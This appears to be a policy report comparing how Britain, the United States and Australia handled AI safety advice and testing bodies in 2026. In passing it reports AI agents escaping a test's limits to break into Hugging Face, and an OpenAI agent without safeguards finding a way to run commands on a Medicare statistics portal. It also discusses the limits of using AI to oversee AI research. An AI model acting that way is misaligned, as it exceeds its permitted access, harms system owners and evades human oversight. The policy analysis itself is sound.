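| OpenAI | Work by AI agents that an average researcher manages each day, in eight-hour days | About half a day | Nearly six days |

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work there in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. Neither company had fully automated the process. But if AI systems could design a more capable system, and that system could design the next, progress that once took years might take much less time. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that it had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that using AI in AI research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

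They also explained how partial automation could be dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments might learn of such problems late, because companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

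The directors said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but remained "highly uncertain". Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence came from the developers' own estimates. OpenAI's figure, for instance, measures how much work agents do, not how much of it is useful.

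The letter went further than the trends report, in which AISI declined to make forecasts. But neither Inc. Russia nor The Straits Times reports that the directors asked for legislation. The directors planned to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk. They noted that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to their own limits.

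Burnham's decision to have the letter published mattered because AISI has no statutory powers, so it has no legal right to publish against ministers' wishes. He also read the letter's main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. That made the warning hard for his government to ignore later.

### Commitments and duties

Burnham responded on the day of publication, announcing that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would rest on four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers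 are managing the risks. Finally, AI should benefit the public.

The announcement also included £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Budget, on 28 October, came before the letter, so this funding was not a response to it. The government had outlined an extra £120 million for AISI four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Burnham had told the United Nations in September that he would use the G20 presidency to seek global standards for frontier AI.

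| Measure | When the government announced it | Legal duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| G20 agreement on AI | September 2026 | None, unless countries agree on one and pass laws |
| £120 million more for AISI | October 2026 | None |
| Cabinet committee on AI | 30 November 2026 | None |
| AISI's draft standards | 30 November 2026 | None; the standards are voluntary |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Already before Parliament | None specific to building or releasing models |

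The cyber bill would create binding duties, but mainly for other organisations. It covers essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, as well as data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should apply to its own services.

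In October Narayan had proposed amending the bill to deal with AI systems that escape their developers' control, including by identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans. She added that the reporting duty was still under consideration and might apply to the victims of an incident instead of the company whose model caused it (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Burnham's announcement seven weeks later did not change that.

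An exchange between Anthropic and Byrne's committee showed what can happen without a duty. The committee had asked about a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, for which Anthropic had given METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data. Anthropic had removed parts of the published version, and on 4 December it refused to show them to MPs, saying that they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. It accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's second reason is partly sound, because publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the danger that AISI described. But it is not a strong reason for withholding them from a government tester bound to secrecy, and a legal right of access could allow such a tester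 to see them.

### Why Burnham acted when he did

The letter came after months of incidents. In July OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the public learned that another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website. In the last full week of November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the source of these figures gave no breakdown, and some of the increase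 may reflect greater awareness.

Incidents explain the timing better than AISI's advice does. AISI had published worrying results in December 2025 and April 2026, and ministers responded with a press release about growth and a letter to businesses. The extra money and the G20 plan came after the summer's incidents but before the letter. The promised review of whether the cyber bill should cover government services is clearly a response to the attack on the welfare department.

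The letter probably influenced what Burnham said more than the attack on a welfare department did. His warning centred on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, and the attack gave no reason to worry about that. AISI was not his only source, since he had also discussed the pace of progress with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have helped its directors reach Burnham, but it did not by itself make AI a priority. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described the subject as "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. In the same article, Tom Ough of UnHerd says that it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and that the delay reflects poorly on him. This criticism is a little unfair, since Burnham had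 devoted much of his first United Nations speech to the subject two months earlier.

### The case for an international agreement

The government's best argument for acting internationally is that Britain doesn't build the most capable models, most of which come from companies in the United States and China. If one of those companies loses control of a model in its laboratory, the model could attack British computers even if nobody had sold it in Britain. A British law on releases would not prevent that, and the government has said repeatedly that the risks do not stop at national borders. Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with America, Europe, China and the Commonwealth (LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

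Critics reply that Britain could do more without waiting for everyone else. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, supported a Finnish-led declaration calling for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, but Britain did not sign it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, suggested that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly to protect AISI's special access to American models. If he is right, AISI's dependence on voluntary access has made the government less willing to support compulsory testing. Jones still thought Britain could sign and then help negotiate terms with the United States.

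The European Union already places binding duties on foreign developers that offer their models there, so national or regional rules are not pointless just because the companies are based abroad. Stuart Harvey, the head of a British data company, wanted Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks warned that heavy-handed rules would damage British competitiveness. Not all developers oppose regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

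A G20 agreement would need American support, but President Trump told the same United Nations meeting that his country "totally rejects" global control of superintelligent AI. The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. AISI is due to publish its proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Ministers will have to take a position on domestic law sooner. The government is expected to reply to a select committee within two months, so it has until mid-January 2027 to accept or reject the business committee's recommendations on legal access to models and compulsory incident reports.

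## The US AI testing centre in the Commerce Department

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements and has no regulatory powers. In 2026 it lost two directors, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. By November its staff were reportedly answering to the White House.

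President Trump's promise to spare AI companies from burdensome regulation does not fully explain his administration's approach to AI. In June 2026, the administration put export controls on two American models, and their developer had to switch both off worldwide.

### A safety body that defends the industry abroad

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the Commerce Department. The department's main mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", as quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

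The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name and restated its task in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its staff would also:

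- write guidelines on AI security and help companies develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- compare American AI systems with those of rival countries, and look for hidden backdoors in foreign ones;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

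CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation gives the safety body its own competitiveness mandate. If CAISI found an American model dangerous, a foreign government could cite the finding to justify the kind of regulation that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory to hold innovators to national security standards while promising that such standards would not limit them. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. CAISI's later work mostly supports MacKenzie's view, because its staff kept testing models much as they had under President Biden. The word "demonstrable" may have mattered more than the new name, because in 2025 nobody could easily demonstrate the danger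 of a model escaping its developer's control. The following summer, however, OpenAI's agents did escape a test.

### What CAISI tests, and who has to listen

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

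Much of what CAISI has published is about Chinese models. In November 2025 it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In the spring of 2026 it found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

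The public has learned less from CAISI about American models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both companies published documents listing weaknesses that AISI had found but, according to Transformer, none that CAISI had found. CAISI's staff may have reported some privately, but people outside the government had to rely on Britain's AISI for official findings on these models.

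Neither the government nor the companies have a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, or even to answer them. OSHA, by contrast, must answer the Chemical Safety Board by a legal deadline. CAISI also lacks the board's protection against closure because no statute sets out its duties, though a bill before Congress would define them.

### Comparing the budgets

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is less than the $14 million Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board. Journalists agree that AISI has far more money than CAISI, but the ratio in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) differs from Transformer's:

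| Source | CAISI's yearly funding | What the figure includes | AISI's funding by comparison | Implied yearly figure for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million | Money from Congress | About eight times as much | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million | The same, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years | Almost six times as much | Just under $90 million |

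The two sources nearly agree about Britain and differ mainly in whether they count the loan, which came from a federal fund for modernising technology. A loan is a poor guide to what CAISI can spend every year, so the Associated Press ratio is better for comparing regular budgets. If either figure is right, AISI's £360 million in government funding must cover several years.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", because the specialists it needs can earn much more in private companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year.

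### A director removed and an announcement withdrawn

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. Four days later the White House asked him to resign. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only just realised he had worked for Anthropic. Unnamed officials told the Wall Street Journal they thought the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with the company (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times).

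Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the centre. In May NIST announced that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement then disappeared from the department's website without explanation. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The testing apparently continued despite the removal.

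### The June order and the halt to reports

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the opening lines of the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary process with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, tests a model's hacking abilities against a classified threshold. If the model passes the threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
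2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who then get the model early.

The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were to design the process within 60 days. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order does not name CAISI. Under the order, nothing in this process authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models.

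A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure of 30 days was a concession to companies that wanted to release models quickly. The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, so Commerce gained a little influence in the signed version.

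The order covers only hacking. Nobody was told to set a similar threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI also tests for.

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. The paper's unnamed sources said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. He and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had wanted security to count for more in testing. CAISI continued to evaluate models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but the story does not quote her on the halt.

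If the Journal's story is right, officials prevented a safety body from publishing its findings, which is advisory suppression. There is less evidence for this than the number of documents mentioning it suggests. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish again (Senator Budd's office, 2026), and Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick in August to justify the halt (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Both letters cited the Journal's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

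### The reports that still appeared

The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with a chart comparing the best American and Chinese models over time. A gap of 400 points on the chart means the better model has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the better model solves it about 53% of the time (odds of 10 to 9).

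Six days later CAISI and AISI published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best models in earlier tests had managed six or seven. NIST (2026) cautioned that the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that had been put there deliberately. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, so Kimi K3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

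CAISI could still publish research on some Chinese models. The Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research, but that could not have been true of the whole period since June. Khanna complained, citing press reports, that CAISI's latest assessments no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had told CAISI to research the subject and publish its findings where appropriate.

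### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that said it did not create compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

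Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a legally required public process and who had carried out the technical evaluation. They understood that the department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. Officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. On 26 June the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after discussions with the administration.

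CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it described as the outcome of a contest among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Fall was more involved afterwards. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he held talks with Anthropic about restoring access.

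The usual problem with safety advice is that officials hear warnings and fail to act on them, as happened with Britain's housing officials and OSHA. In the Anthropic case in June, the US government acted within days, but apparently without giving much weight to the civilian experts it employed to judge the danger. Their findings might have supported a narrower or a stronger restriction, but the public cannot tell because nobody has published them.

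### Fall's departure and the unpublished framework

Fall resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, but a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

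CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finished the voluntary testing process in August but had not published it by 10 September. Developers and their customers therefore had no public version of the rules determining which models the government would see first.

### Self-policing and a new task force

In September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to the danger of AI causing human extinction, and Trump changed several policies. At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with him. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) summarised it as a promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in the spring, did not sign the accord.

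iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was also considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in September he ordered the executive branch to use it (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float 'hall monitor-type' AI*). CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the country ahead in the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer,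 is one of its vice chairs.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official replied, in effect, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. Both officials spoke anonymously, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, also anonymous, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

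The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Those controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

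Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines do not include any role for CAISI either. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked the Associated Press what government testing was for if companies were to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. Government testing and hired evaluation are not interchangeable, because a company can limit what a hired evaluator sees and can end the contract. But CAISI's access is voluntary too, so its main advantage is that the companies do not pay it.

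### Deregulation, secrecy or rivalry

The events have different explanations, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Event | Best explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New name and tasks, June 2025 | Deregulation and competitiveness | Official statement |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Feud with Anthropic | Press reports; unnamed officials on the motive |
| Withdrawal of the announcement, May | Struggle over who runs testing | Unnamed sources on who ordered it |
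| Government access cut from 90 days to 30, June | Deregulation | Signed order; lobbying firm's account of the draft |
| Halt to assessments, June | Rivalry and secrecy | Unnamed sources |
| Export controls, June | Security concern | Official action; press reports on CAISI's small role |
| Testing process kept unpublished, August–September | Secrecy | CBS News |
| Voluntary accord, September | Preference for self-regulation | Public commitments |
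| Staff answering to the White House, October–November | Rivalry over control | Unnamed officials |

The halt to assessments is the hardest to classify. Suppressing bad news about American products would be an obvious motive, but no source reports that a company asked for the halt. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers and publicly called for it to get more money and responsibilities. Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow the release of models. His complaint was about the testing itself, and the Journal's sources did not name him among the people who stopped publication.

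Secrecy is a better explanation, since the halt came just as the government was setting up a classified testing process. But a strict policy of secrecy would have blocked the report on Kimi K3, which described the same kind of hacking ability that the NSA planned to measure in private. The government may have had less to protect with Kimi K3, because the model was publicly available and other people could test it.

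Rivalry among officials explains the timing of the halt. It was supposed to last while officials carried out an order that gave other agencies work CAISI was already doing. Some officials complained to the Journal about this duplication, and others saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. A national security memo published that month also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. The officials were involved in the dispute, and people who lose influence in a reorganisation tend to talk to reporters more than those who gain it.

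Arguments about competitiveness mostly supported CAISI. Budd argued that its reports help American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and help other researchers improve their tests. The five Democratic senators wanted a public process set out in law, though they did not ask for the reports to resume. They feared that customers who could not predict when Washington might switch off an American model would choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June controls, but the controls may not have caused the rise.

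OpenAI had a commercial interest as well. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if national security officials could judge a model too risky. Developers already had a working relationship with CAISI, which could not block releases. A company may well prefer such a tester to an intelligence agency that has the president's attention. OpenAI's argument may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason not to treat its support as proof that CAISI was an effective check.

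Deregulation therefore helps explain why pre-release testing stayed voluntary after the government had seen what the models could do, and why the September accord relied on the companies to police themselves. It does not explain why officials who favoured tighter security took work and publicity away from CAISI in 2026.

### Whether CAISI should answer to the White House

Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the argument about prominence, because the people who decided what to do about Anthropic's models worked in or near the White House, and CAISI's results played little part in the decision. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and in Transformer's view AISI had more influence across government than CAISI. The argument about money is weaker, because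 Congress sets CAISI's budget and the White House can only ask for more.

Some results also need to be kept secret. Developers give CAISI models with their safeguards removed, and a detailed account of how such a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. White House staff could decide more quickly what CAISI may publish and what only the NSA should see. Even Budd, who wanted the reports back, praised the NSA's expertise and hoped it would work with CAISI.

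Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. No report on the new arrangement gives an example of this. But the removal of Burns suggests that the White House will choose a director for reasons unrelated to technical skill, and staff who saw this may be more cautious about what they write. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, added that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

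Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can check either judgement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for funding. They could check the tests without publishing them, though this would take some extra time. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

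CAISI would not be neutral if it stayed in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote growth. For that reason, some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. It would not be neutral in the White House either, because the task force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

The British case suggests that a testing body's place in government matters less than its freedom to publish. AISI's directors could publish their November warning from inside the Cabinet Office because Burnham wanted it published. CAISI's staff would need Trump's consent to publish a similar warning.

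## Australia's dropped and revived AI rules

Australia's government proposed binding rules for AI in September 2024. It dropped them in December 2025, after economists had advised that early rules could reduce the country's gains from AI and ministers had made productivity growth a main aim of their second term. No rule about reducing burdens on business appears to have blocked the proposal. The government proposed different rules in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website.

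### The ten guardrails

In early 2024 the government set up a temporary group of 12 AI experts to help develop options for compulsory rules in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggested such rules might cover testing and transparency. The group's work informed a proposals paper that Ed Husic, the industry minister, published that September. The paper gives a fair idea of the direction of the experts' advice, though ministers decided what went into it.

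It set out ten duties, which officials called guardrails. An organisation would have had to:

- publish who was accountable for following the rules, and how;
- identify and reduce risks;
- protect its AI systems and manage the quality of their data;
- test models before release and monitor them afterwards;
- make sure that people could oversee a system and intervene;
- tell users when they were dealing with AI or its output;
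- give people a way to challenge decisions that affected them;
- share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain;
- keep records that outsiders could check;
- obtain an assessment showing that it complied.

These duties would have bound the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it, if the use was high-risk. Officials proposed to judge risk by the possible harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, and to society. A hospital that used AI to decide which patients to treat first would probably have been covered, and a shop that used it to write advertisements would not. The paper also proposed covering general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

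Ministers could have put the guardrails into law by amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework to amend them consistently, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024). The next month, a Senate committee recommended the single act and wanted it to list general-purpose models as high-risk, as reported in ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026, after it had already dropped the guardrails.

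### The Productivity Commission's advice

The Productivity Commission is the government's independent adviser on economic policy. In an August 2025 interim report, it urged ministers to pause work on the guardrails until they had finished reviewing where existing laws fell short. It considered AI-specific regulation a last resort, justified only if existing laws could not deal with a harm even after changes that applied to any technology.

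The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, equal to about 4.3% of Australia's annual output at the time (roughly A$2.7 trillion). It expected AI to raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at least 2.3% over the decade, and output per hour worked by about 4.3%.

That figure estimates the value of using AI, not what the guardrails would have cost. A 1% reduction in the gain would have meant a loss of about A$1.2 billion, and a 10% reduction nearly A$12 billion, but the estimate gives no basis for judging how large the reduction would have been.

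Industry groups gave similar advice. The Business Council of Australia wanted the government to rely on existing laws where possible. The Tech Council had estimated the gains from generative AI alone at A$45–115 billion a year by 2030, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The council's members are companies that sell the technology, so they had an interest in a high figure.

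The commission had a good argument that existing laws already cover some harms from AI. A bank that refuses someone a loan because of their race breaks discrimination law whether an employee or a computer made the decision. A second law for decisions made by computers would add paperwork and could leave courts unsure which law applied.

Australia also had a case for waiting to learn which rules it needed. Suppose an AI law costs companies A$100 million a year. It prevents A$300 million of harm a year if it targets the right danger, but no harm if it targets the wrong one. Officials have an even chance of choosing correctly today and will know the right choice in two years. If they legislate now and can never correct the law, the expected net benefit over ten years is A$500 million. If they wait two years, it is A$1.6 billion.

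But if they can legislate now and correct a mistake after two years for free, the benefit is A$1.7 billion, so acting early is slightly better. They have an even chance of needing the correction, so waiting is better only if the correction would cost more than A$200 million. That is plausible for a law with certificates and audits, since companies will have spent money complying with the old version. Waiting also makes sense only if it is safe and somebody is collecting the evidence.

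Some experts thought they already had enough evidence. In the same month as the commission's report, EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reported that 64 specialists in AI and public policy had assessed five dangers, and that the vast majority found current laws inadequate for all five. Greg Sadler, the lead author, who runs a charity that campaigns on AI safety, accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft, but objected that no regulator was responsible for general-purpose models. The experts' estimates of future deaths were guesses, but the legal gap Sadler described did not depend on them.

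### A plan without guardrails

The National AI Plan of December 2025 largely followed the commission's approach. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, established laws would remain "the foundation", and each regulator would deal with AI in its own field. Ministers promised to add rules if needed.

Experts disagreed about the government's approach. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the idea of finding gaps in the law first. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as generating text. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, complained that the government had dropped the guardrails "with almost no explanation".

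The government also scrapped a permanent expert body that it had promised to set up after the temporary group. Region (2026) reported that the government had spent almost A$200,000 looking for members. Scrapping the body weakened the case for waiting, because its members could have told ministers when the evidence had changed. The decision does not amount to advisory suppression, since the body never existed to give advice.

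The Australian AI Safety Institute took over part of that role. Ministers announced it in November 2025 with about A$30 million in funding. Its purpose is to evaluate new AI capabilities and support "timely actions" on risks (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). It tests models, publishes research and advises ministers and regulators, who are supposed to tell it about gaps in the law. It has no statutory powers, so, like Britain's AISI, it cannot make a developer hand over a model.

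The institute is part of the industry department, whose minister, Tim Ayres, is also trying to secure AI investment for Australia. The department therefore has something close to a dual mandate, though the institute makes no regulatory decisions. The institute's best-documented advice to ministers was its contribution to a review of the OpenAI break-in. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot tell which recommendations came from the institute.

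### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, using an internal version that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get private data from a national health statistics agency, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read some internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

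Emails and text messages tabled in Parliament show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the timeline:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
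| From the email until the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past training and testing runs. It sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then the company had known about the break-in for weeks.

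The public learned of it in late September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

### Accepted, proposed and enacted

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by his department and several agencies. He told reporters that they included compulsory reporting by AI companies, as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the published text recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the government can follow the recommendation in full and still decide against a reporting rule.

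But the same day, ministers separately proposed a duty to report. In a joint statement quoted by iTnews, they described compulsory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia.

| Status in early December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The 18 recommendations, including those to consider compulsory reporting and changes to criminal law |
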